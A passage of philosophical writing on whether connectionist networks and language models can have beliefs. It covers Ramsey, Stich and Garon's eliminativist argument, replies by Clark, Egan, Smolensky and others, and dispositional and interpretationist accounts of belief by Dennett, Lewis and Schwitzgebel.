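Network B had the same design and training as network A, except that its training included a seventeenth sentence, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the extra sentence would be one extra node. When Ramsey and colleagues compared the weights of A and B, they found many differences spread throughout and could not single out anything as the new piece of information.

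Comparing weights one by one exaggerates how different two networks are. Even two networks trained on the same sentences will usually have different weights throughout if those weights start at different random values. Exchanging two hidden units in Network A, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the network's answer to any input. It would have been more informative to continue training Network A on the new sentence and record what changed, though the overlap in the codes suggests that those changes would have been widespread too.

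### Two arguments from one example

Ramsey and colleagues drew two arguments from these networks, and an answer to one may leave the other untouched.

One argument concerns the causes of judgments. In common sense, beliefs are separate states that can each be active or idle. But when Network A judges that dogs have fur, it uses many weights, biases and hidden units, each of which also helps to store other sentences. According to this argument, no part of the network is therefore the belief that dogs have fur, and it makes no sense to ask whether the network's information about cats played a role in its judgment about dogs. If human memory works like this, nothing in people's heads is a belief either.

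The other concerns kinds, and Ramsey and colleagues credited Fodor with suggesting it. Networks A and B both store the information that dogs have fur. So would a third network trained on a few more sentences, a fourth trained on a few fewer, and so on indefinitely. All these networks would differ from one another as much as A and B do. According to Ramsey and colleagues, they share no projectable feature that a connectionist could describe, and to a connectionist they are only a "chaotically disjunctive set". In common-sense psychology, however, everyone who believes that dogs have fur belongs to a psychological kind, about which one can generalise.

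This second argument threatens the empirical bet even among systems of the same design. If two networks with 16 inputs and four hidden units share nothing of interest when they store the same fact, it seems optimistic to expect a network and a person to share more.

### Looking for a separate state

Some critics replied to the first argument that networks like A are too small to be serious models of memory. Dennett, among others, doubted that anyone could train such a network on thousands of propositions. Critics also pointed out that we can tell Henry once where the keys are, whereas adding a fact to a network seems to require massive retraining. Ramsey and colleagues answered that they had defended only a conditional, which is true even if such networks are bad models of people. This is a fair answer as far as people are concerned. Language models have since shown that networks can store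 many facts.

Other critics granted that the networks were worth discussing and tried to find beliefs in them.

#### Hidden coding

A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory. Someone who inspected the memory would have trouble locating the sentence, yet someone who knew the system could erase it without changing the others. Perhaps a network also stores its propositions separately, in a way that nobody has noticed.

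Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they could not rule out separate coding, and that discovering it would seriously undermine their case. They argued that critics had to show that it exists, since its mere possibility is no reason to believe in it. This was reasonable in 1990, when nobody had a good way to look for it. But their first premise could still be tested by experiment, and researchers later tried to change single facts inside language models.

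#### Activation patterns

Several people, including Gary Cottrell and Adrian Cussins, suggested that the belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of hidden activity that the sentence "Dogs have fur" produces. The pattern's four values, 21, 75, 73 and 12, define a point in a four-dimensional space, and a different sentence would normally produce a different point. Each pattern is a distinct state with its own effect on the output.

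Activation patterns do not last as long as many beliefs do. Ramsey and colleagues asked their readers whether kangaroos are marsupials. Most had presumably believed for years that they are, without thinking about it that day. A network like A has only one pattern of activity at a time, and it has the pattern for "Dogs have fur" only while it is processing that sentence. So activation patterns might serve as occurrent beliefs, but not as standing ones.

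#### Dispositions to produce patterns

Network A always has the disposition to produce the pattern (21, 75, 73, 12) when it receives the code for "Dogs have fur", just as a sugar cube is soluble even when it is dry. Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested, roughly, that this disposition could be the standing belief and the pattern itself the occurrent one.

Ramsey and colleagues agreed that such dispositions last, but denied that they can be active or idle in the way common sense requires. Suppose a network like A stored Clouseau's beliefs. Given the sentence "The butler is lying", it would produce a certain pattern and answer "true". It would also have dispositions to respond to "The hotel is closed" and "The train is out of service". They saw no way to make sense of the claim that one of these other two dispositions helped produce the answer about the butler while the other did not, since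 the same weights underlie all of them.

The demand may be too strict, because symbolic theories would also have trouble meeting it. Egan notes that a symbolic mind doesn't store enough sentences to cover all of a person's standing beliefs. Defenders of the language of thought therefore treat many standing beliefs as dispositions too, and Egan thinks they had not explained how such beliefs enter into reasoning. She sees no reason why a connectionist must explain standing and occurrent beliefs in the same way. The weights and training history might explain standing beliefs, while current activity might explain occurrent ones.

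I think this is the most promising of the three suggestions, but Network A is a poor test of it. Clouseau reasons in steps. He recalls that the hotel is closed and then draws his conclusion. Network A goes from a sentence to a verdict in a single pass, without retrieving any other sentence along the way. A network that worked in steps might produce the pattern for the hotel on one occasion and the pattern for the train on another. The question about Clouseau would then have a clear meaning, even if the same weights had produced both patterns.

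### Can overlapping information act separately?

#### Clark's counterfactual test

The philosopher Andy Clark proposed a way to say which belief caused an act without finding a separate state for each belief. According to Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, Clark's test was whether the person would still have acted if she had not had the belief. For example, a witness sees a car crash and dials 999. She wouldn't have dialled if she hadn't believed there had been a crash, but she would have dialled even if she hadn't believed that cats have fur. By this test, the first belief was a cause of the call and the second was not, however her brain stores them.

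We could apply a version of this test to Network A. When it answers "true" to "Cats have legs", the answer might depend on its training on "Dogs have legs", or on "Cats have fleas", whose code differs by only two input units. We could train many copies of the network without one sentence or the other and see how often the answer changed. This would give at least one meaning to the question of which sentence the answer depended on, a kind of question that Ramsey and colleagues thought made no sense for a network.

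Stich objected that the test fails in exactly the cases he and his colleagues had used. Suppose Clouseau reached his conclusion from his belief about the train. Without that belief, he might well have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. The test would then wrongly imply that the belief was not a cause. Stich added that such cases are common, because people often have several reasons for the same conclusion.

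This is a good objection to the simple test, but any attempt to define causes by what would have happened otherwise faces the same difficulty. It can arise with two sentences in a symbolic database, where we can settle the matter by watching which sentence the program retrieves. The objection therefore shows that we need to know about the process as well as the outcome. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, later used a theory of causation to say when a network carries out a given computation over its internal representations.

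#### Forster and Saidel's counterexample

Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel looked for a network in which stored items share their weights but act separately. In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (1994), they took the 1990 argument to rely on the principle that if the units and connections that encode one representation are active, then so is every other representation they encode. They offered a network as a counterexample. Egan describes it as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation.

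A small example, which is not theirs, shows how the principle can fail. An output unit has two inputs. The code for a proposition *p* is (1, 1) and the code for *q* is (1, −1). We store *p* by adding 0.5 to both weights, and *q* by adding 0.3 to the first weight and subtracting 0.3 from the second. The weights start at zero and end at 0.8 and 0.2, and each carries information about both propositions.

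When the unit receives *p*, its total is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0. The change we made to store *p* contributes 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 of this, and the change we made to store *q* contributes 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. So the information about *q* is present in both of the weights being used, but makes no difference to the answer. We can also delete it by undoing the second change, which returns the weights to 0.5 and 0.5. The total for *p* is still 1.0, while the total for *q* falls from 0.6 to 0.

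Ramsey replied to Forster and Saidel in the same year. His main criticism was that no part of their model is really both distributed and separately active. One could criticize the example above in a similar way, because the unit contains only the weights 0.8 and 0.2, and there are many ways to write these as a sum of two parts. We chose the division that matches the codes for *p* and *q*, and it is not obvious that this makes each part a state of the unit.

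One reason to prefer that division, though, is that it predicts what will happen when we remove one of the parts. The more serious limitation is that the division works so cleanly only because the two codes' contributions cancel exactly. The codes in Network A overlap without cancelling, and its hidden units do more than add. So the general principle is false, but that doesn't settle how far the sentences in Network A can act separately.

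#### Distributed and superposed storage

The example also helps to separate distributed storage from superposed storage, which are easy to confuse. Storage is distributed if each item is spread over many weights. It is superposed if the same weights hold many items, as Stich (1994) explains in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, a review of Clark's book *Associative Engines*. If a designer gave every proposition a hundred weights of its own, storage would be distributed but not superposed, and one set of weights could be in use while all the others were idle.

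According to PhilArchive, Daniel Haybron argued in 2000 that if there is a problem with explaining a network's behaviour by particular items of stored information, it comes from superposition, not distribution. He then adapted an account of Clark's to give a preliminary theory of causation in networks, and concluded that even superposition doesn't rule out such explanations or make them empty. His claim that distribution isn't the problem seems clearly right. It implies that we learn little about whether a network has separate beliefs from finding that a fact is spread over thousands of weights. We also need to know what else those weights do, and whether it interferes.

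#### Causes at a higher level

Egan objected to an earlier step. A pattern spread over many weights can have effects, so a network's representation of a proposition may cause something even if no separate part of the network carries it. Ramsey and colleagues would have to show that distributed representations cause nothing, and she found no argument for this in their paper.

They could answer that they never needed to show it. Their complaint was that we can't say that one representation was active and another was not, and this would be a problem even if all of them had effects. Egan's other argument addresses this complaint more directly. She argued that something can be separate at one level of description without being separate at the level below. Her example was the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which has a distinct role in genetics, although she thought its chemical structure was unlikely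 to have one in biochemistry. It is an odd example, because in the 1950s biochemists had traced the disease to the replacement of one amino acid in haemoglobin. But the general point doesn't depend on it, since a traffic jam can cause someone to miss a train even though no theory of engines mentions traffic jams.

Clark made a similar point about explanation in *Beyond Eliminativism*. He argued that a good high-level description may group physically quite different mechanisms, and that talk of beliefs may do this even if no belief is a discrete state of the processing. He developed the idea with one of Churchland's examples, a network that classifies sonar echoes as coming from mines or rocks. Clark agreed in *Dealing in Futures* that this network is too simple to believe that it has detected a mine. But we would say the same of a symbolic program that could only sort mines from rocks, so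 the lack of inner sentences can't be the reason the network has no such belief.

Clark would say that a machine with many such networks knows about mines if it can recognise, discuss, avoid and defuse them. That claim describes the skills of the whole machine, and he saw no reason to expect any one part to contain the knowledge.

It is less clear whether beliefs, on this view, cause anything. Stich reports that Clark once insisted that we must be able to say which belief caused an act, and offered the counterfactual test as a way to do so. In *Associative Engines*, however, Clark denied that folk psychology has to treat beliefs as straightforward causes. This second reply rejects the demand for separate causes instead of meeting it, and others have defended versions of it at length.

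Clark added two requirements of his own. A believer must be able to judge that it has misapplied a concept in the past, and must sometimes have conscious experiences that involve the concept. Stich doubted that his cat could meet the first requirement, but his family would certainly have said that the cat had beliefs.

### Believing *p* as a condition on weights

These replies concern causes, but Smolensky addressed the argument about kinds in *On the Projectable Predicates of Connectionist Psychology: A Case for Belief*. He defined believing *p* as a condition on a network's weights that networks with quite different weights can all meet.

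An illustration with single units shows how this could work. A threshold unit adds up its weighted inputs and answers "true" if the total is above a fixed threshold, here 1. Let the code for *p* switch on the first and second of its three inputs, and the code for *q* the second and third. Here are three such units:

| Unit | Weights | Total for *p* | Answer to *p* | Total for *q* | Answer to *q* |
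|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 | 1.4 | true | 1.3 | true |
| Second | 2.0, −0.5, 0.1 | 1.5 | true | −0.4 | false |
| Third | −1.0, 2.5, −2.0 | 1.5 | true | 0.5 | false |

No weight is similar across all three units. The first weight is positive in two of them and negative in the other. But every unit of this design that answers "true" to *p* satisfies one inequality, where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are its first two weights:

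*w*₁ + *w*₂ > 1

The set of such units has a simple definition in terms of weights and a threshold, the sort of vocabulary connectionists use, so it is not chaotic. If "no feature in common" means that no such definition exists, the claim is false for these units.

It is harder to say whether the feature is projectable. The inequality restates, in terms of weights, that the unit answers "true" to *p*. We can't infer from it how the unit answers *q*, and the table contains both possibilities. If the feature marked a natural kind, we would want to be able to infer something more from it.

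Suppose a trainer corrects a unit on *p* by adding 0.1 to each weight whose input is on. The total for *p* rises by 0.2, and the total for *q* rises by 0.1, because the two codes share one input. This happens in all three units, whatever their weights were. So it is a law for units of this design that training on *p* raises the total for *p*, and raises the total for any other proposition in proportion to the overlap between the codes. The first half of this law resembles the everyday generalisation that people who are told something tend to remember it, which Ramsey and colleagues had used as an example of projectability.

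But this law depends on the code. If another unit's code for *q* shared no inputs with its code for *p*, training it on *p* would have no effect on *q*. The law holds across units with different weights but not different codes, so it gives no reason to expect believers with different architectures to have much in common.

A single inequality of this sort does not cover Network A either. A threshold unit adds a contribution from the subject of a sentence to a contribution from its predicate. To accept "Dogs have fleas" and reject "Fish have fleas", it would need a larger contribution from dogs than from fish, but to accept "Fish have fins" and reject "Dogs have fins", it would need the reverse. It can't have both, and all four sentences were in the training set, so Network A needs hidden units. Some condition on its 73 numbers still amounts to answering "true" to "Dogs have fur", but that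 condition is much more complicated than a sum, and a connectionist might have no use for it except to restate what the network does.

Forster and Saidel also challenged the claim about projectability, and Ramsey was later inclined to agree with them. His reply offered a revised account of what the 1990 paper should have said. The argument about causes has held up better than the argument about kinds, at least as the original paper stated them.

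A definition by weights also leaves open whether the weights represent anything. In his review of Clark's book, Stich asked when a network whose weights change gradually in training begins to represent a pattern, and when it would count as misrepresenting one. He found that connectionists often spoke of representation without explaining what they meant. Ramsey went further and argued that the notion played no real explanatory role in their theories. If he was right, a unit could satisfy the inequality for *p* without having any state that is about *p*, which is a problem for representational accounts of belief.

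### From a mistaken theory to no beliefs

If the argument about causes succeeds, and human memory has no separate states of the kind common sense assumes, then common sense is wrong about beliefs, but beliefs might still exist.

Ramsey and colleagues knew this, and no one had a general rule for telling cases like light, which survived a change of theory, from cases like demons, which did not. They thought the best available test was whether the new theory contains anything similar enough to what the old one described. Eighteenth-century chemists, for example, explained heat as a fluid called caloric. Physicists later explained it as the motion of molecules, which are nothing like caloric, and concluded that caloric had never existed. Ramsey and colleagues thought that distributed networks likewise contain nothing similar enough to beliefs, though they admitted this was a judgment call.

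The philosopher William Lycan disagreed. He expected the word "belief" to refer to some information-bearing inner state that only a mature psychology would fully describe, and he accepted that this state might have few of the properties common sense gives it. Ramsey and colleagues replied that by this standard we could say that phlogiston, which chemists once thought burning things give off, exists after all and is really oxygen.

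Stich came to think that this reply was a mistake. In *Do True Believers Exist?* he asked how the premise that common sense says many false things about beliefs could lead to the conclusion that beliefs do not exist. One answer relies on the theory that a word refers to whatever fits nearly all the descriptions associated with it. On a strict version of that theory, a few errors would show that there are no beliefs, but the same standard would also imply that almost nothing in our current theories exists. On Lycan's view, it is hard to see how any number of errors could show that there are no beliefs. In 1990 Stich and his colleagues had assumed that the right theory of reference lay somewhere between these two. He now thought that no theory was correct for such cases, and that the claim that beliefs do not exist is therefore probably neither true nor false.

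Stich and Ted Warfield also wrote a reply to Clark and Smolensky, which Stich cites in his 1994 review to support his doubt that the existence of beliefs depends on what ordinary people think about them. If it doesn't, showing that networks violate or respect propositional modularity can't establish whether they have beliefs. If it does, he adds, philosophers should find out what ordinary people think instead of making claims about it from the armchair.

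This retreat concerns the word "belief" more than the facts about networks. No theory of reference determines whether a network can lose one piece of information and keep the rest, or use one piece without using another.

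## Accounts of belief that need no separate inner states (1971–2026)

Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that common sense takes beliefs to be separate inner states. Daniel Dennett and David Lewis had tried to describe believers without requiring such states long before 1990, and Frances Egan, Radu Bogdan and Eric Schwitzgebel did so later. On any of their accounts, a distributed network could have beliefs if it behaved or functioned in the right way. The difficulty is defining the right way strictly enough to exclude thermostats but broadly enough to include believers other than people.

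### The intentional stance and real patterns

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour we can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He later called this strategy the intentional stance. We work out what the system ought to believe, given what it has encountered, and what it ought to want, given its needs. We then predict that it will do whatever is sensible given those beliefs and desires. A neighbour who saw Sydney put beer in the fridge and then mow the lawn in the sun can guess that Sydney will go to the fridge next, without knowing anything about Sydney's brain.

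Dennett added that whether something counts as an intentional system depends on how a particular observer tries to predict it, which seems to make having beliefs depend on who is watching. In *The intentional stance* (1987) he considered this problem by imagining Martians who are extremely good physicists. They track particles to predict the ink marks on the tape that reports the day's closing share prices, and never treat anyone as a buyer or a seller. Dennett thought they would still be missing something real. A broker can order the same shares by telephone, by letter or with a nod, and the effect on the market is the same even though the particles move quite differently. The Martians could predict every case without noticing what the cases have in common.

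In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explained that such a regularity is real if it gives us a description of the data that is shorter than a list of every item. One of his examples was a picture of black and white bars made of 900 dots. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits, or yes-or-no answers. If nine dots have the wrong colour, we can state the short rule for the bars and then list the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to pick out one dot among 900, so the exceptions add only 90 bits. The bars are a real pattern even though the picture does not follow the rule exactly. If a random half of the dots had the wrong colour, the rule would not shorten the description, so there would be no pattern.

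Predictions from beliefs and desires also have exceptions, but they need far less information than a forecast of every neuron would. On this view, a belief is real in the same way as a chair's centre of gravity, which can't be found by taking the chair apart. In *True Believers*, Dennett wrote that having a belief might be like having a virus, which is an objective fact about a person's insides, or like having style or talent, which depends partly on interpretation. He drew on both ideas, arguing that the pattern is objective but that only someone who takes the intentional stance can see it.

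Dennett's account allows some indeterminacy in what a creature believes and wants. Two people could describe a noisy picture by different rules, with different lists of exceptions, and save the same number of bits. Likewise, Dennett accepted that if two assignments of beliefs and desires made equally good sense of a creature's whole history, no deeper fact would settle which was right.

The thermostat is an awkward case for Dennett because we can predict it by supposing that it wants the room to be at 65 degrees and thinks that closing a switch will warm it. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a further condition, that explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires should unify cases that no simpler explanation unifies. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different sights and smells, and physiology is unlikely to reveal anything common to all these episodes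 but absent from the rest of its behaviour. A thermostat fails the condition because a single mechanism explains everything it does. The condition is harder to apply to a language model. The same arithmetic produces all of its answers, including the nonsensical ones, so it does not identify what the model's sensible answers about Paris have in common.

### Defining belief and desire together

Beliefs and desires produce action only together, so defining either one by behaviour seems to require the notion of the other first. Schlosser (2020), in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, notes that most philosophers regard this circularity as a serious problem for behaviourism, while functionalists have a standard solution. Lewis had applied that solution to mental terms in 1972, using a device from the logician Frank Ramsey to define all the terms at once by their joint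 causal role.

A theory of three sentences is enough to show how it works:

1. Standing before an open fridge with beer in it causes the belief that there is beer in the fridge.
2. Hours of work in the sun cause the desire for a beer.
3. The belief that there is beer in the fridge and the desire for a beer together cause a walk to the fridge.

We first replace each mental term with a variable:

There are states *x* and *y* such that standing in front of an open fridge with beer in it causes *x*, working for hours in the sun causes *y*, and *x* and *y* together cause a walk to the fridge.

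This is the theory's Ramsey sentence, and it contains no mental terms. We can now use it to define both of the terms we removed:

Someone believes there is beer in the fridge if and only if there are states *x* and *y* related in this way and she is in *x*. She wants a beer if and only if there are such states and she is in *y*.

The definition is no longer circular, because it identifies *x* and *y* only by their relations to each other and to fridges, sunshine and walking. A realistic theory would have thousands of sentences, some of them false. Lewis therefore required only that the states fit the theory closely enough, and better than any other states do.

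The definition doesn't require *x* and *y* to be in different places. In the threshold units that illustrated Smolensky's reply, *x* could be the condition that the first two weights add up to more than 1, and *y* could be another condition on some of the same weights. But the third sentence requires *x* and *y* to cause something, so anyone who applies Lewis's method to a distributed network has to accept that a condition on many weights can be a cause.

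According to Schlosser, behaviourists can use the same device if they let the variables stand for whatever underlies a creature's dispositions to behave. They must then admit that there are inner causes, but they need not say what those causes are like.

### Common sense without an architecture

Egan thinks that ordinary people have a theory much like this and nothing more. Her examples include the generalisations that someone who fears *p* does not want *p*, and that someone who believes *p*, and comes to believe that *q* is true if *p* is, will come to believe *q*. Like Fodor's, they hold only if other things are equal, and they leave open how a brain or a computer realises beliefs and desires. She calls this reading of folk psychology minimalism.

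Her evidence comes partly from children, who have the concepts of belief and desire by age six or seven. Developmental psychologists have found no sign that children this age have any view about how these states are realised. Adults largely agree about what particular people believe, even though they disagree about what beliefs are, or have no idea.

This evidence shows that people can use the concept without a view about architecture, but it doesn't quite show that the concept has no architectural requirements. Children can talk about gold without having heard of protons, even though an atom must have 79 of them to be gold. Someone who thinks that "belief" names whatever inner state a finished psychology discovers could accept all of Egan's evidence.

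Minimalism differs from behaviourism because Egan requires a believer's behaviour to come from its own inner states. She imagines a robot that behaves exactly like a person because Martian scientists operate its limbs and voice by remote control. We could predict the robot's behaviour well by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, but they would not be the robot's own. Similarly, a court would not convict someone of murder if a hypnotist had controlled his movements.

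The philosopher Martin Davies thought common sense required more than this. Someone who infers that Oscar is unmarried because he is a bachelor, and infers the same about Elmer, uses her concept of a bachelor both times. Davies argued that a single inner state must therefore mediate both inferences. Smolensky's networks have no such state, because their pattern for coffee varies with the context. Egan replied that common sense assumes only that both inferences show mastery of one concept, and that how this mastery works is a question for cognitive scientists.

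In *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, Bogdan presented eliminativists with a dilemma. If common sense requires only that some mechanism implements our beliefs, no discovery about networks could refute it. If it requires separate, sentence-like structures with parts, networks could refute it, but nobody has shown that common sense requires them.

Showing this would require a systematic way of getting from the beliefs we ascribe to structures in the head, and Bogdan doubted that one exists. We can say that David believes the sand is hot even if David is a small child or a chimpanzee, speaks no language, and thinks about sand quite differently from us. We can also say that a woman saw the boat or that she saw that the boat was approaching. The grammar differs, but nobody concludes that she has one visual system for objects and another for facts. Bogdan even suspected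 that everyday psychology succeeds because it ignores architecture, since people want to know what someone will do with her information, not how her brain produces it.

### Alice and Clouseau again

Ramsey and colleagues held that when a person has two reasons for an action or belief, there is generally a fact about which one produced it. In their examples, Alice had two reasons to go to her office, and Clouseau had two reasons to think that the butler was lying. These cases are the best test of an account without separate inner states.

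Lewis's method alone doesn't settle which of Alice's beliefs and desires caused her trip to the office. Suppose we add her two beliefs and two desires to the theory. She is in all four states, and either pair would normally send her to the office. To find out which pair did so today, we have to look at what happened in her. Egan can say that the desire to see the assistant caused the trip, and that a distributed pattern realised that desire. If the pattern for the assistant was active just before Alice set off, and the pattern for e-mail was not, there is a fact about which desire caused the trip, as common sense expects. If the two patterns can't be told apart even in their effects, it is hard to see what that fact would be.

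A follower of Dennett would look for more behaviour. Suppose someone tells Alice on the way that her assistant is ill. She stops, looks disappointed, then decides to go anyway to send her e-mail. She would have gone without the first reason, so Clark's simple test wrongly implies it was not a cause. But her pause and disappointment show which reason she had been acting on. Likewise, if Clouseau learns that the trains are running after all, he may briefly withdraw his accusation before remembering the hotel.

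This handles most of the realistic cases. It fails only if nothing Alice would do, say or feel could distinguish the two reasons. In that case, Ramsey and colleagues could still insist that one of them was the cause, whereas Dennett would deny that there was anything more to know. Bogdan's reply is more radical, since he doubted that the causal roles in everyday explanations are meant to follow actual paths through the mind. That would protect folk psychology from any discovery about networks, but it would also make it unclear what we are asking when we ask why Alice went.

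### Block's lookup table and the problem of strictness

In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that could pass any test of conversation and yet, he argued, have no intelligence. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation of up to an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. Nobody could build it, because if a conversation has twenty remarks and there are a thousand sensible choices for each, the table needs 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, entries, far more than the number of atoms in the earth. But if having beliefs simply meant behaving in the right way, such a machine would have them, whether or not anyone could build it.

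Egan's requirement does not exclude the table, because nobody operates it by remote control. Lewis's definition excludes it only if we are strict about what counts as a state. Otherwise, we could count the enormous group of places in the table that follow a mention of beer in the fridge as a single state, *x*, and being in *x* would tend to produce remarks about beer.

The natural restriction is that a believer must use the same information on many occasions, instead of having a separate entry for each. This seems right, but it means that we would have to examine a system's insides, not just its behaviour, before calling it a believer. We would also need some way to tell when two answers draw on the same information. Someone who accepts Rudolfo the alien as a believer on his behaviour alone would have to change their mind if he turned out to contain a lookup table.

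The restriction doesn't count against language models in the way people sometimes suppose. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of twenty tokens. No network has nearly enough weights to store a separate reply to each, so a model that answers well across a wide range of them must reuse what it has stored.

Block had also argued in 1978 that functional definitions are either too generous or too strict. The three-sentence theory illustrates both problems. A toy vehicle could satisfy it with two switches. A beer detector turns on one switch, a timer that runs in sunlight turns on the other, and the motor drives the vehicle to the fridge when both are on. Few people would say the vehicle has a belief. Block's own example was a nation whose citizens pass signals by radio as the parts of a mind would. He doubted that the nation as a whole would have a mind.

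We can exclude such cases by adding enough sentences from human psychology to the definition, such as how quickly people forget or how their mouths water at the thought of a drink. But this would also exclude an intelligent alien that never forgets and has no mouth. If we keep only the platitudes that everyone knows, the alien qualifies again, but the nation may too. Nobody has found a principled way to decide which sentences to include. The choice also affects the empirical bet, because if we write a human peculiarity into the definition, all believers share it by definition, and we can no longer *discover* that they do.

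### Believing as having a profile

In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, Schwitzgebel (2012) compares having a belief with having a personality trait. To be extraverted is to enjoy parties, talk readily, like meeting new people and so on. An extravert's brain explains why she has these dispositions, but having them is all there is to being extraverted. Similarly, each belief has a stereotype, a cluster of dispositions that people would regard as characteristic of someone who has it. To have the belief is to match the stereotype well enough.

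The dispositions are behavioural, phenomenal (concerning conscious experience) or cognitive. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge is disposed to go there if she wants one, to feel surprised if the fridge is empty, and to conclude that she needn't go to the shop. These dispositions hold only if other things are equal, so a person can believe that her friend's new trousers are hideous and still praise them out of kindness.

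Schwitzgebel calls this account superficial and counts that in its favor. He supports it with two imaginary cases. In the first, a future brain scanner finds a sentence in Andi's language of thought that means "giraffes are born six feet tall", stored where beliefs are supposed to be. But Andi guesses that newborn giraffes are about three feet tall, is surprised when a zookeeper corrects her, and never acts on the stored sentence. In the second, aliens from Beta Hydri trade gold for molybdenum, plan to get more of it and feel pleasure when they succeed, though we know nothing about their biology. Schwitzgebel expects most people to deny that Andi has the belief and to agree that the aliens value molybdenum over gold. Based on Lewis's treatment of pain, he thinks Lewis would have agreed about the aliens but not about Andi.

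The account also allows for partial belief. A mother says that her son doesn't smoke marijuana, but feels suspicious whenever he comes home late with red eyes. Schwitzgebel says that she partly matches the stereotype for believing that he smokes it, and that once we have described her dispositions, there is no further fact about whether she believes it.

### The objection from cognitive science

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, think there is a great deal left to find out. On their view, the mother may have two contradictory beliefs stored in separate fragments of memory, and different situations call up different ones. Lewis admitted to something similar, though his point did not depend on sentences in the head. He had believed that a certain street ran roughly east to west, that a nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel.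 Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that separate stores would explain how such beliefs survive together, while a list of dispositions only describes the result.

They make the same complaint about causes. A fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it. Likewise, they argue, a disposition to go to the fridge needs some mental event to set it off, such as the activation of a representation. In their view, that representation then causes the behavior we attribute to the belief. Schwitzgebel answers that a belief can cause an assertion in the same sense that fragility can cause a glass to break, and that if fragility can't, we have also been wrong to say that glasses break because they are fragile.

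Their experimental evidence is harder to answer. People sort cards faster and make fewer mistakes when asked for the spades and clubs than when asked for the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts. Both instructions pick out the same cards, so the difference presumably comes from how people represent the task. In another experiment, people read "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". When a 3 then flashed too briefly for them to notice, they responded faster to an 8, but flashing an 8 did not speed up their response to a 3. They had apparently drawn the inference unconsciously, and only in the valid direction.

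A third example concerns how beliefs change. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people do the very dull task of turning knobs, then paid them to tell the next participants that it had been fun. Those who received $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who received $20. The usual explanation is that $20 was reason enough to lie, while people who lied for $1 could keep thinking well of themselves only by deciding that the task hadn't been so bad. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that beliefs are inner states governed by psychological laws, and that cognitive scientists, not ordinary speakers, should say what those laws are.

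These findings are good evidence that people have structured representations, but the claim that those representations *are* the beliefs goes further. Schwitzgebel could accept every result as a discovery about how human brains produce the dispositions that make someone a believer. The two sides disagree about whether the best explanation of human belief is also an account of what belief is in general.

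Schwitzgebel replied in *Industrial-Grade Realism about Beliefs That P* (2019). He attributed four commitments to his critics: that a belief that *P* normally requires a stored representation with the content *P*; that this representation is either present or absent; that rational action comes from beliefs and desires interacting because of their contents; and that a specific set of beliefs and desires, rather than others with almost the same content, causes each action. He thought these commitments suited the cognitive science of the 1970s and 1980s better than deep learning, and that keeping them was risky. But he argued that anyone who lets the representations differ greatly from the beliefs we ascribe can no longer say, for example, that Sydney went to the fridge because of a representation of beer in the fridge.

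Mandelbaum replied in the comments on the post that the description was fair, apart from some quibbles, and that he would accept the risk. He thought evidence for a language of thought was growing, even in insects, and that deep learning was not a model of the human mind. If he is right about people, deep networks might be less like human believers than their behaviour suggests.

Schwitzgebel's *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023) argues against the last of the four commitments. In its example, Cynthia goes to get a beer. We could say she acted on the belief that there is beer in the fridge, that there is Lucky Lager in the fridge door, or that there are at least three cheap bottles in the usual place. If such descriptions vary in nine independent ways, with ten options for each, there are a billion of them. It seems absurd that one exact subset of the billion caused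 her to stand up. This is a strong objection to the idea that every difference in wording marks a different inner cause, but it is weaker against Alice's case, because sending e-mail and seeing an assistant are not two descriptions of the same thing.

In *How Beliefs are like Colors*, Curry (2021) thinks that the beliefs we ascribe in everyday life are distinct from the inner states that cognitive scientists posit, and that interpretationism fits the everyday ones. He compares everyday beliefs to colours. Physicists can measure how much light a surface reflects at each wavelength, but surfaces that differ in this respect can look the same colour, and one surface can look different to different observers. Schwitzgebel and Mandelbaum both found the distinction between everyday beliefs and inner states reasonable when Curry suggested it in 2019. If we accept it, a language model could have everyday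 beliefs without having anything like the states that cause human behaviour.

### "Schmelief" and belief*

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel argues for using the word "belief" superficially, based on what people want from the word. He imagines two friends, Trina and Jordan, who are both disposed in every way like someone who thinks that plaid dungarees are hideous, and who differ only in their deep architecture. If we insisted that Trina *believes* it and Jordan merely *schmelieves* it, we would soon want a third word for what they have in common, because that is our reason not to buy either of them dungarees. We would also use this word for new acquaintances, since we don't know their architecture. Schwitzgebel concludes that the third word would do the job that "belief" does now.

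The argument is convincing about everyday life but less so about science, where someone might have good reason to study Trina and Jordan separately. The example also assumes that their dispositions match completely, including how they would respond to evidence, forget and change their minds. Real systems with different architectures may well differ in these ways, and even a superficial account would then have to include those differences. In *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), Schwitzgebel said he would give up his view if researchers found the structure that a person has whenever she believes that her daughter is at school.

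Schwitzgebel's full account includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, and nobody knows whether machines have any. He therefore defines a second notion, belief*, which leaves experience out. A language model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if:

- it consistently gives this answer when someone asks directly;
- it often produces the same information when it bears on some other question;
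- it rarely denies it, denies what obviously follows from it, or writes as if it did not know;
- it commonly draws a further conclusion that follows from this and its other beliefs*, or gets into a state that makes drawing it easier, when the conclusion matters to what it is about to write;
- all of these dispositions are fairly stable unless it receives evidence to the contrary.

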